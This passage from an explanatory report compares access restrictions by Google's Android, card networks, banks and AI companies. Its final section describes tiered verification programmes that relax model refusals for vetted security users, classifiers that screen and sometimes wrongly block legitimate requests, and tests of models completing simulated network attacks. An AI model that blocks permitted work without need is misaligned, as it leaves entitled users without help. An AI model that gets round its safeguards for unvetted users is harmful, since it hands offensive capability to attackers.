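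Some of that rise could come from better scanning or from criminals producing many slight variations of one app. Even so, malware from browsers and messages is very likely a serious problem. The figures are much weaker evidence against app stores that inspect what they distribute, because Google does not report those stores separately.

#### The objections

F-Droid, a store for free and open-source Android apps, has the most to lose. Its team inspects an app's public source code, builds the app and usually signs it with F-Droid's own key. Google's plan disrupts this because a verified developer must claim each app's identifier, the unique name Android uses to recognise it. F-Droid says it cannot make developers register with Google. It is also unwilling to claim the identifiers itself, because that would give it exclusive rights to distribute other people's apps. In September 2025 it warned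 that the rule would "end the F-Droid project" in its current form.

F-Droid also argues that the rule is unnecessary because Play Protect already disables known malware from any source. It adds that Google Play has repeatedly carried malware. Play Protect only partly addresses Google's argument, since a repeat offender can profit from each new app until the scanner recognises it.

Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, objects that malware makers can also register and that dissidents often cannot safely give their names. It also fears that authoritarian governments will press Google to block apps they dislike.

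More than 40 organisations signed an open letter asking Google to drop the plan. CADE's *Civil society groups oppose Google’s planned mandatory developer registration for Android* lists the Tor Project and the Free Software Foundation among them. The signatories complained that registration would let Google collect intelligence on its competitors, according to TechRadar's *Proton, Tor, AdGuard among 40+ asking Google*.

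The digital rights group EFF, which also signed, pointed out that Google was fighting a court order. The order came from a lawsuit by Epic Games, which had also sued Apple, and it required Google to stop punishing developers who used competing app stores. EFF thought registration could give Google "a new lever for maintaining its app store monopoly".

#### The concessions

Google has made exceptions for hobbyists and experienced users. It opened free accounts for students and hobbyists in August 2026, and Pogorelec reports that it has since raised their limit from 20 devices to 50. This is enough for a student sharing an app with a class, but not for a volunteer whose app has 5,000 users.

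Experienced users can install unregistered apps through Google's "advanced flow". *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) lists the steps. The user turns on a developer setting, confirms that nobody is pressuring them, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours. They can then allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. People who install apps from a computer with ADB, a programmers' tool, can skip the wait.

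The delay is a reasonable defence against a scammer who phones someone, pretends to be from their bank and talks them through installing an app. An F-Droid user who chooses the indefinite option should have to go through the process only once, though many newcomers will probably give up. Keep Android Open also objects that the process runs through Google Play Services, which Google can change without updating Android itself. Google could therefore tighten or remove the exception at any time.

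Google also narrowed the first stage of the rule. Frey had written that it would cover any app installed on a certified device in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. When it took effect there on 30 September 2026, it covered only apps from participating stores, such as those run by Google, Samsung and Xiaomi. It therefore left out apps downloaded from websites and messages, which were the main danger according to Google's own figures.

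#### The position in December 2026

The rule still applies only to participating stores in those four countries. The worldwide expansion will start in January with seven app distributors and reach every source of apps over several months.

Google says that registered apps now account for more than 99% of Android installs. Forsythe writes that Google registered 99% of the apps on Google Play automatically, so the figure does not show that developers accept the rule. F-Droid is still operating, and it announced a completely rewritten version of its app days before the first stage began (Mehta, 2026, *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown*).

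#### Why Google acted

The timing fits both a commercial motive and a security one. Google announced the rule 25 days after an appeals court upheld the order in the Epic case, and in a year when Play Protect found about twice as many new malicious apps as the year before. The makers of LineageOS, a version of Android without Google's services, say that "both things can be true at once" (quoted in Holwerda, 2026, *LineageOS and Android’s upcoming developer verification*). In their view, fraud is a real problem, and control over developers is a convenient side effect of Google's solution.

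The details of the rule suggest that security was the main reason for it. Google chose the first four countries because fraudulent apps had hit them particularly hard, and Brazil's banking federation and the Indonesian and Thai governments welcomed the plan. They may have encouraged Google to act, though Frey mentions no law that required it. The $25 fee is small, competing stores can continue to operate, and the exceptions reduce Google's control. If Google had mainly wanted to eliminate competing stores, it would probably have made a stricter rule.

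Commercial interests may be a better explanation than malware for why Google made itself the only registrar of developers. Google could have let stores that inspect source code vouch for their own apps, and blocked any store that distributed malware. Instead, it has published a guide to help developers on open-source stores register with Google.

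## What set off the restrictions by card networks and banks

Unlike Apple and Google, which deal directly with the developers they restrict, Visa and Mastercard rarely deal with the merchants that take their cards. They make rules for banks, which apply them to merchants, often through another company. A merchant that can no longer take card payments may therefore struggle to find out who made the decision.

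### How a network's rule reaches a merchant

Suppose someone buys a game with a card on itch.io, a website where independent developers sell their work. The site passes the card details to a payment processor, such as Stripe or PayPal. The processor sends the payment request to an acquiring bank, which handles card payments for merchants. The card network forwards the request to the bank that issued the buyer's card, and that bank approves or refuses the payment.

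A similar chain of contracts connects the developer to the network. Mastercard licenses the acquiring bank, the bank has a contract with the processor, the processor has one with itch.io, and itch.io has one with the developer. Mastercard (2026) holds the bank responsible for every merchant's compliance with its rules, including merchants that signed up through a processor. To protect itself, the bank requires the processor to follow the same rules, and the processor requires the same of itch.io. The developer has no agreement with Mastercard but still can't accept card payments for a game if Mastercard's rules forbid the sale.

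A merchant can't avoid these rules by changing banks, because they apply to every acquiring bank that handles Mastercard payments. Visa has its own rules, and few online shops can do without either network.

Acquiring banks also have their own money at risk. If a buyer disputes a payment, perhaps because a thief used the card or the goods never arrived, the buyer's bank can take the money back in a chargeback. The acquiring bank normally recovers the money from the merchant, but it bears the loss if the merchant has disappeared.

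### Limits on fraud and disputed payments

Both networks set limits on how much fraud and how many disputes they will tolerate. These are the main ones:

| | Visa, in most regions | Mastercard |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | 1.5% of payments, if there are at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes a month | 1.5% of payments, if there are at least 100 chargebacks a month; a more serious category starts at 3% and 300 |
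| Acquiring bank, across all its merchants | 0.5%, with higher fees from 0.7% | 0.5% and 0.7%, under a programme that starts in April 2027 |

Visa (2025) limits a merchant's fraud reports and disputes, added together, as a share of its completed payments made without the card present, which are mostly online. Visa cut this limit from 2.2% on 1 April 2026. One payment with a stolen card can count twice, because the cardholder may both report the fraud and dispute the charge.

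Visa charges $8 for each report or dispute at a merchant over the limit, according to the payment company Checkout.com's *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*. A shop with 100,000 payments and 1,600 reports and disputes in a month has a rate of 1.6%, so it could owe $12,800. The fees start only if a merchant exceeds the limit more than once in 12 months.

Mastercard's fees rise the longer a merchant stays over the limit. TabaPay's *Network Monitoring Programs* lists no charge for the first month, $1,000 for the second and $100,000 a month from the nineteenth, or $200,000 for merchants in the more serious category. The count resets only after a merchant stays under the limits for three months in a row.

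The bank's limit can matter more to a merchant than the merchant's own limit. Suppose a bank's merchants take 4 million online Visa payments a month, with 14,000 reports and disputes, or 0.35%. The bank then accepts a ticket seller with 1 million payments and 12,000 reports and disputes a month. The ticket seller's rate of 1.2% is within Visa's limit for merchants, but it raises the bank's overall rate to 0.52%, which is over the limit for banks. At $4 for each report or dispute, the bank could owe $48,000 a month for the ticket seller's alone, which gives it good reason to drop the seller even though Visa would tolerate it.

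Mastercard will soon give banks a similar reason. According to ChargebackHelp's *Mastercard GMAP Compliance for Merchant Portfolios*, a bank that is over the limit for 19 months or more could lose its Mastercard licence under the 2027 programme. Mastercard will also lower its 1.5% limit for merchants in stages, to 0.9% in 2031.

#### The list of terminated merchants

A merchant dropped for fraud, excessive chargebacks or breaking the rules may have trouble finding another bank. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) requires the old bank to add the merchant to a shared database called MATCH within five days of deciding to end the contract. Other banks must check it before accepting a new merchant. The database also matches owners' names, addresses and phone numbers, and it catches similar spellings such as "Easy" and "EZ", so starting a company under a new name may not help.

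A bank may still accept a merchant on the list, but many would rather not take the risk. The entry lasts five years. Mastercard may remove it sooner if the bank made a mistake, or if the merchant was listed for poor data security and has since fixed the problem. The manual has no similar provision for a merchant that has brought its chargebacks under control.

The limits fit the abuse explanation well. They depend on measured fraud and payment disputes, whatever the merchant sells, and merchants can see the limits in advance. The networks also have rules that depend much more on judgement, and those have caused most of the public disputes.

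### Operation Choke Point

In November 2012, lawyers at the US Justice Department proposed a new way of stopping fraudulent merchants, by investigating the banks and payment processors they used. They called the project Operation Choke Point. Many of these merchants had obtained people's bank details and were taking money directly from their accounts, through a payment processor with an account at an ordinary bank. The lawyers decided not to pursue the merchants themselves because they were numerous and could easily change their names.

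The department sent 60 subpoenas between February and August 2013, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *The FDIC’s Role in Operation Choke Point and Supervisory Approach to Institutions* (2015). The FDIC insures bank deposits and supervises many smaller banks, and 20 of the subpoenas went to banks it supervised. In January 2014 Four Oaks, a North Carolina bank, agreed to pay a $1.2 million penalty, more than the roughly $850,000 in fees it had earned from the processor concerned.

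Critics accused the government of using the operation to cut off lawful businesses it disliked, especially payday lenders, which make small, short-term loans at very high interest. They pointed to the FDIC's 2011 list of "high-risk" merchants, which included both frauds such as Ponzi schemes and lawful businesses such as tobacco shops and ammunition dealers.

Official investigators disagreed about how much the critics had right. The House Oversight Committee's *DOJ’s Operation Choke Point Secretly Pressured Banks* argued that the operation focused mainly on payday lending and that the Justice Department had misused a law meant to punish fraud against banks. The department's internal ethics office found that the department's lawyers had looked at only a small number of payday lenders, which they had reason to suspect of fraud. It found no evidence that they had targeted lawful businesses,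 according to American Banker's *Choke Point lawyers treated lenders properly*.

The FDIC Office of Inspector General looked at 23 banks and found that the FDIC had pressed some of them over payday lenders, but not over any other business on the list. The office considered the FDIC's part in Choke Point itself "inconsequential". Even so, the list had given some bank executives the impression that the FDIC wanted them to avoid those merchants, and that impression can lead a bank to drop a customer without an order.

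They had some reason to worry. The same audit describes how the FDIC had tried to stop three banks from making loans against expected tax refunds. When persuasion failed, it sent hundreds of examiners to review 250 tax preparers in 36 states, unannounced, to gather evidence against one of the banks. By April 2012 all three had stopped making the loans. The FDIC had the legal power to act, but it never finished a written policy telling banks what it expected.

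Starting in September 2013, the FDIC withdrew its references to high-risk merchants. It also barred its staff from getting a bank to close a deposit account only because the customer might harm the bank's reputation. The Justice Department announced the end of Operation Choke Point in August 2017. The Intercept's *More Trump Populism* (2017) objected that Choke Point had been effective against consumer fraud.

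Choke Point clearly shows liability leading to restriction, although the government acted because of fraud. Banks could have dropped lawful lenders even if the Justice Department meant to pursue only fraudsters, so the official findings don't establish how many lawful businesses lost accounts.

### Pornhub and Mastercard's rules for adult sites

On 4 December 2020 a New York Times column by Nicholas Kristof reported that Pornhub, one of the world's most visited pornography sites, carried videos of rape and child sexual abuse. Anyone could upload videos without proving who they were. Mastercard and Visa opened investigations, and on 8 December Pornhub limited uploads to verified users.

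Two days later Mastercard stopped its cards from working on Pornhub, saying it had confirmed illegal content on the site. Visa suspended payments while it continued to investigate. Pornhub then removed all videos uploaded by unverified users, which made up most of its library.

The abuse was serious, and the networks' response was fairly well targeted. Later that month Visa restored payments to sites run by the same owner that showed only professionally made videos. But publicity probably determined the timing, since campaigners had been complaining about Pornhub for much of 2020 and PayPal had cut it off in November 2019, while the networks acted within a week of the column. Commercial interest was at most a minor factor, because the networks gave up fees and did not compete with Pornhub.

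In April 2021 Mastercard announced stricter rules for all adult sites, which took effect that October. The main requirements in Mastercard's manual are these:

- The site has to check a government identity document for everyone who uploads content.
- The uploader must have written consent from everyone shown, and must have verified their age and identity.
- The site has to review all content before publishing it, and monitor live video as it happens.
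- It must resolve complaints within seven business days, and remove illegal content immediately.
- It sends its bank a monthly report on complaints and on content that someone has flagged as possibly illegal.

These rules affect people who are two or three steps removed from any card payment, such as a performer in a video someone else uploads. The bank also pays Mastercard $500 a year to register each site. A large site can spread the cost of reviewers over many subscribers, but a small one may not be able to afford them.

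Some banks were more cautious than the networks. In August 2021 OnlyFans, a site where people sell subscriptions to their own videos and photos, announced that it would ban sexually explicit content. Its founder blamed banks that had refused to deal with the company. OnlyFans dropped the plan six days later, saying it had received the assurances it needed.

A lawsuit led to a further restriction in 2022. A woman sued Visa and Pornhub's owner over a video of her made when she was a child. On 29 July a federal judge refused to dismiss her main claim against Visa because the company had allegedly kept processing payments while knowing about such material. Within a week, Visa and Mastercard blocked the use of their cards to buy advertisements on Pornhub. The site had already removed its unverified videos by then, so legal risk explains the timing much better than a rise in abuse does.

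### Steam and itch.io

In July 2025 the Australian campaign group Collective Shout published an open letter to executives at PayPal, Mastercard, Visa and other payment companies. The group criticised the companies for handling payments for "No Mercy" and other games that depicted rape and incest, according to *Mastercard denies pressuring game platforms, Valve tells a different story*. "No Mercy" had already left Steam, the largest shop for computer games, in April.

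By 16 July Valve, which owns Steam, was removing certain adult games. It also added a rule against content that might break the standards of its payment processors, or of the card networks and banks behind them. Later that month itch.io hid almost all its adult games from search and browsing because it had little time to work out which ones the payment companies would object to. Notebookcheck put the number of hidden games at more than 20,000.

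404 Media's *Credit card companies are hurting the future of video games* argued that few people would defend the games Steam had removed, but that itch.io's decision also affected serious creative work. Students and new developers often publish on itch.io because anyone can upload a game and charge any price or give it away.

#### Who made the decision

Mastercard denied responsibility, saying in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) that it had "not evaluated any game or required restrictions of any activity" on game sites. It said it allowed all lawful purchases but required merchants to have controls against unlawful ones, including illegal adult content. Visa told people who complained that it made no moral judgements about legal purchases and that it asked banks for extra safeguards when a merchant faced a higher risk of illegal activity.

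Valve gave a different account, saying that Mastercard had refused to talk to it directly and had instead spoken to processors and their banks. According to Valve's statement, reproduced in GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025), the processors rejected Valve's explanation that it tried to sell any legal game, and cited Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand.

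Rule 5.12.7 makes Mastercard's denial less convincing. The rule forbids illegal sales, but also any sale that "in the sole discretion" of Mastercard may damage its goodwill. One example is material that is "patently offensive and lacks serious artistic value". A legal game can still break this rule, so Mastercard does not promise to allow every lawful purchase.

The rule also lets Mastercard fine the bank $200,000 for each merchant involved. If a bank keeps 20 cents of every $100 in sales, one fine equals its earnings on $100 million of sales. A cautious bank might well tell a shop to remove doubtful games without waiting for Mastercard to judge any of them, so Mastercard and Valve could both be telling the truth.

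Banks acted on their own in at least part of this case. Valve said one of PayPal's banks had stopped handling all Steam payments in certain currencies that July, which also affected people buying ordinary games. Itch.io reported that Stripe's banking partners prevented Stripe from supporting sexually explicit content, which the card networks generally allowed.

Itch.io soon began to make free adult games visible again but kept those for sale hidden. The price should not have mattered if the site had objected to the games' content. The campaign probably triggered the restriction, and pressure from payment companies explains it better than abuse does, since the games mostly contained fictional scenes rather than recordings of real victims like those on Pornhub.

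### Banks that closed other banks' accounts

De-risking became widely known when banks dropped other banks as customers. A small bank in Belize can't make payments in US dollars on its own, so it keeps an account at a large international bank, called a correspondent, which makes the payments for it. If a Belizean shop buys refrigerators from Florida, the correspondent sends the dollars. It can see the payment but usually knows little about the shop, because the shop is another bank's customer.

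In December 2012 HSBC agreed to pay US authorities about $1.9 billion for failing to stop Mexican drug traffickers from laundering money through its accounts and for handling payments that broke American sanctions. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for breaking sanctions. These penalties were far larger than the fees from a small foreign bank's account, which might be only tens of thousands of dollars a year.

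Large banks responded by closing many of these accounts, often across whole regions. The number of active correspondent banks fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018, according to the Bank for International Settlements. The Caribbean and the Pacific islands were among the most affected. In Belize, most banks lost at least some correspondents.

Regulators said they did not want this. In 2014 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, told banks to judge customers case by case rather than drop whole classes of them. But it could not promise that a bank would escape a penalty if the bank kept a risky customer and made a mistake. The bank's choice resembles the earlier payment example, in which one criminal among 10,000 customers made the whole group unprofitable.

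New capital rules also contributed to the restrictions. After the 2008 financial crisis, banks had to hold more capital, which made small accounts less profitable even when they were safe. A correspondent bank might therefore have closed some of them even without the penalties. Still, the heavy penalties help explain why banks left whole countries rather than just raising their fees.

### The political reversal

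In the United States, complaints about de-risking grew into a political campaign against "debanking". Conservatives said banks had closed their accounts because of their views, and cryptocurrency companies made similar complaints. On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (2025), an order against denying people services because of their politics, religion or lawful business.

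According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Guarantees Fair Banking for All Americans* (2025), the order told banking regulators to stop using "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will make a bank look bad. The FDIC had cited this risk when it pressed banks about payday lenders. The Small Business Administration also told banks in its lending network to stop debanking and to report on their compliance, according to ICBA's *OCC releases findings on large bank debanking activities*.

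Regulators have largely done what the order asked. In October 2025 the FDIC and the OCC, which supervises national banks, proposed a rule to remove reputation risk from their supervision. The OCC also began reviewing complaints and made it easier to report debanking on its website, according to Cooley's *OCC Releases Initial Findings From Debanking Review* (2025). The final rule followed on 7 April 2026, according to the OCC's *2026 news releases* (2026).

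#### What the OCC found

The OCC also investigated the nine largest national banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citibank. It published preliminary findings in December 2025 (OCC, 2025) and a fuller report on 14 October 2026. Between 2020 and September 2025, all nine had policies that may have led them to refuse or limit services because of customers' beliefs or lawful business. Some of these policies covered whole industries, such as coal, oil exploration and firearms, according to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026).

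The head of the OCC called the report "irrefutable evidence" that banks had discriminated, and CBS News ran a similarly strong headline, *Top U.S. banks dropped customers over political and religious views, regulator says* (2026). Evidence that a bank had a restrictive policy is weaker than evidence that it closed particular accounts because of that policy. Refusing to lend for a new coal mine is also quite different from closing a gun dealer's current account. The OCC was carrying out a presidential order that already assumed banks were at fault, another reason to look for the individual cases behind its conclusion.

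The findings suggest that withdrawing official pressure is not enough to restore access. The FDIC had dropped its list of high-risk merchants years before 2020, yet large banks still had their own restrictive policies. Many may have had other reasons for these policies, such as pressure from shareholders and campaigners.

#### Whether access has changed

There is little evidence yet on whether excluded customers have got their accounts back. The OCC's review ends in September 2025, less than two months after the order, so it can't show what the order achieved. Better evidence would be the number of accounts that banks closed, refused and reopened in each industry before and after the order.

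Banks now have a political reason to keep controversial customers, and an April 2026 rule bars their regulators from objecting on grounds of reputation alone. But a bank can still lose money from fraud or pay a penalty for money laundering, so the change should help a lawful gun dealer more than a small foreign bank whose customers its correspondent bank can't see.

The order should help adult game developers least, because it is directed mainly at banks and their regulators. Mastercard's June 2026 rules, issued ten months after the order, still let the company fine a bank over a lawful sale that Mastercard thinks will damage its brand.

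## How AI companies have opened and restricted their models since 2019

Facebook, Twitter and Heroku opened their platforms first and restricted them later, but OpenAI started with restrictions. It withheld a language model in 2019, vetted the users of the next one in 2020, and did not offer self-serve access until November 2021. Since April 2025, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have both added conditions on access, most of them for work that involves hacking.

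### From GPT-2 to open sign-up

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The company said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications". It released a much smaller version instead, then larger ones in stages. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019), the pauses between releases gave OpenAI time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

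OpenAI imposed this restriction because it predicted misuse, before anyone outside the company had had the chance to misuse the model. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI watched for malicious use during the staged release and found none, and that other researchers had meanwhile built copies of GPT-2. OpenAI released the largest version that November. By then others had published larger models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". The delay may have been useful practice, but by the end it did little to limit access to models of this kind.

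OpenAI did not publish its next model, GPT-3. From June 2020 it offered access through an API to people who had filled in a form about their background and their reasons for wanting it. Tens of thousands joined the waiting list, according to Educative's *Accessing the OpenAI API*, and OpenAI admitted them in batches. It also reviewed each developer's projects, and its rules banned sexual, violent and political content, among other things. As with GPT-2, no incident had prompted these controls, and Shevlane concedes that OpenAI's motives were partly commercial.

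Reviewing each project did not stop its users from misusing the model, as happened with the game AI Dungeon in 2021. The game's maker, Latitude, used GPT-3 to continue any story a player typed. OpenAI found that some players were producing sexual stories about children, and pressed Latitude to stop them. In April Latitude introduced a filter and said its staff might read stories that the filter flagged. Players complained that the filter blocked innocent phrases, such as a mention of an eight-year-old laptop, and said they had thought their stories were private. Some moved to NovelAI, a competing service that launched that June on an open-weight model.

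This was the first of OpenAI's restrictions with a clear incident behind it. A reviewer could have examined AI Dungeon thoroughly and found a harmless fantasy game. The abuse came from what players typed later, so catching it required screening their requests.

On 18 November 2021, OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3 and let anyone in a supported country sign up and start using it. OpenAI (2021) credited "progress with safeguards", and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 more broadly available to developers* (2021) mentions a free filter that helped developers detect abuse in their own apps. OpenAI kept the right to review apps before launch, though IT Pro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available* could not establish whether OpenAI would still check every project. Competition may have sped up the decision, since the Israeli company AI21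 Labs had opened a comparable model to anyone in August.

### Identity and ownership checks in 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI announced that organisations might have to verify their identity before using some of its future models. Someone had to submit a government identity document from a supported country on the organisation's behalf, according to *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* (Singh, 2025). OpenAI said it wanted to reduce unsafe use of its models.

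A commercial dispute more likely prompted the ID check. Earlier that year, OpenAI had said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have "inappropriately distilled" its models. Distillation means training a model on answers collected in bulk from another model, which costs much less than training one from scratch. Outlook Business' *OpenAI to Require ID Verification for Businesses to Access Future AI Models* connects the check with that episode and with intellectual property theft. In an angry post on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*, a developer made the same case and called the check ineffective and intrusive.

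OpenAI required verification from developers who wanted summaries of its o3 model's reasoning. This supports the developer's view of the motive, because those summaries would help someone train a competing model but would be of no special use to a fraudster writing emails.

OpenAI has since made the check part of how it sells many products. Under its *API Organization Verification*, customers must provide an original, physical document and sometimes a selfie, and each person can verify only one account or organisation. Nobody at OpenAI can manually override a refusal, but refused customers keep the access they already had.

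In September 2025, Anthropic began restricting access based on who owned its customers. It already refused to serve China and several other countries, but a Chinese company could get around this through a subsidiary elsewhere. The new rule excluded any company in which owners from unsupported countries held more than 50%, directly or indirectly. A Singaporean firm that was 60% owned by a Chinese company would lose access even if its use of the models was harmless.

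Anthropic named no single incident. It argued that Chinese law could require such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude, its family of models, to help build competing models. The first reason concerns national security and the second is at least partly commercial. Anthropic gave up some revenue, so the rule was not simply a way to make more money. But it applied to a whole category of customers, regardless of what each one was doing, and in that respect it resembles the banks' de-risking more than a response to abuse.

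### The restrictions on hacking in 2026

Software that helps find security flaws is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A program's owner and a thief can use the same words to ask a model to find the program's weaknesses. AI companies could tolerate this while models were poor at finding flaws.

In February 2026, OpenAI added safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex because testing had led the company to rate it "high" for cybersecurity. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating on the company's own risk scale, where only "critical" is higher. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate an attack and described the safeguards as precautionary. They included classifiers, programs that screen requests for suspicious activity. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a way for security professionals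 to avoid being blocked by them.

Most applicants only had to prove their identity with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona checked. A smaller group could ask for models with even fewer limits.

#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic went much further on 7 April, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in testing the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

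Anthropic gave the model only to members of Project Glasswing and some other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch, which Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, and more than 40 others got access. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including water and power companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

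The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos, by having it attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed it. Because this result came from outside Anthropic, it is harder to argue that the company was just seeking attention when it called the model too dangerous to sell. Anthropic's choice of partners also counts against a purely commercial motive, because they included Google, whose models compete with Claude.

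#### OpenAI's criticism and its own limits

OpenAI responded on 14 April with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its existing model with fewer refusals, and limited it to vetted users. In its announcement, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI nevertheless argued that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that the announcement never mentioned Anthropic and that anyone wanting the best tools still had to fill in an extra application form.

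About a week later, the press reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had criticized Anthropic's approach. On 30 April he announced that GPT-5.5-Cyber would go to "critical cyber defenders", in a post that Neowin reproduces. OpenAI had already been limiting a model of this kind before Altman's criticism, so the announcement was not a change of course. OpenAI also released the ordinary GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says the Cyber version was meant to be more permissive, but not much more capable. Unlike Anthropic, which was withholding a model, OpenAI was restricting permission to do certain things with one.

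OpenAI illustrated the difference between its access levels with a published security flaw. When someone asked for a program that exploited the flaw, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused. For a user with Trusted Access, the model wrote the program and a server to test it on, but would not attack a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber would also attack a live target.

OpenAI limited GPT-5.5-Cyber because of the model's abilities and because it had removed some of the model's refusals, not in response to an incident. In the UK institute's simulated attack, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos in three, which is no real difference with so few attempts. Anthropic had expected a rival to need six to 18 months to release something comparable, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), but OpenAI took less than a month.

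#### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic soon adopted a method similar to OpenAI's. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to members of its restricted programme. The two are the same model with different safeguards. When a Fable user asks for something risky in cybersecurity or biology, a classifier passes the request to a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at the time). Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously, so they also caught some legitimate requests.

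Anthropic said in April that it needed better safeguards before it could offer a model like Fable widely. Two months later it considered its safeguards good enough and released Fable, though abuse had not fallen. By then a competitor was also selling similar abilities. Axios observes in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that selective access gives both companies "the best of both worlds", since they can keep hacking skills from criminals and still make money from the model. Days after the release, Anthropic took both versions offline to comply with a US government order (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

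Anthropic's policy on identity checks also dates from June. Its trigger is harder to identify than those of the other restrictions, because the release of a much more capable model and the government's intervention both came that month. Either would have given Anthropic a reason to want to know who its users were.

#### Results without the model

In August Anthropic began offering narrower access to Mythos 5. Business customers could have the model scan their own code and receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they could not prompt the model directly. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that direct access is the greatest danger because it lets a malicious user steer the model towards an attack.

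Google had done much the same with texted login codes on Android. This works well if the customer's need is predictable, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to try something Anthropic has not thought of. The freedom to try such things was the main attraction of open platforms.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic had also been running a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals whose work its safeguards blocked. The programme had a single level of access, which covered the Opus and Sonnet models but not Mythos. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic divided it into three tiers and included the newest Mythos models in all of them. The members of Project Glasswing are moving to the highest tier.

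The tiers differ in how far the safeguards relax. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the conditions:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids or transfers between banks |
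| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Proof of identity or of the business, and a description of the work | Also proof of experience in testing | Also authority to test such systems, and an account of what Red Team Access still blocks |
| Approved users | No default limit, but an individual's approval covers only that person | 75 | 25 |
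| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each application with the US government |

An independent researcher applying for Defense Access needs a paid account and a physical identity document, and may also need to take a live selfie. Organisations must also confirm that they use multi-factor login and replace their API keys every seven days. From 15 December, those keys will no longer be enough, and staff will need to use phishing-resistant login.

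The proof required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. An established testing firm can show one recognised credential, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a recent, redacted report, contract or client reference. A company testing its own systems must name the team and its leader and show that it has a serious security programme. All three must also confirm that they run background checks.

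Every administrator counts towards the user limits, so a company with 70 testers and six administrators who aren't testers would be one over the limit of 75. All its teams would then lose access until it removed someone.

Anthropic requires members of every tier to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. It makes an exception for organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos, but only for their internal work. Security firms often promise their clients confidentiality, so the retention requirement may deter some firms more than the paperwork does.

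Applicants whom Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days. Approval for cybersecurity does not relax the limits on biology, for which Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program.

An approved organisation can use the models on its own systems but needs further permission to use them in work for customers. Anthropic will consider services whose staff run the model and give customers the finished results, or defensive products that hide the model from their users. It does not yet accept products that let customers send their own requests to the model. A start-up can therefore get Mythos for its own security team but cannot build an open-ended security assistant on it. This is a large restriction compared with the early platforms, which wanted outsiders to build unexpected products.

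### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI renamed and reorganised its programme in August 2026. Daybreak Blue is for ordinary defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and advanced research. Individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18, but only organisations can currently apply for Red. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use and how much the applicant could contribute to security in general, and a large contract does not guarantee approval.

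OpenAI forbids members from reselling their access or building it into products for customers, though it has a separate programme for partners. Approval does not change how long OpenAI keeps a customer's data. Its published rules, unlike Anthropic's, include no user limits or review times.

They also left less room to correct mistakes, at least at first. According to a help page from August, applicants who failed verification could neither retry nor appeal. That month, OpenAI found a fault in its checks and removed Blue access from the individuals affected. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

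For advanced work, Blue allows only slightly more than the public version, and most of the extra access comes with Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports how often three versions answered requests for such work, which included combining several flaws into one attack. The public GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them, the Blue version 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which required Red, 95%. Blue was not designed to allow these requests, so the figures do not measure how useful it is for everyday defence.

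#### Which models each tier covers

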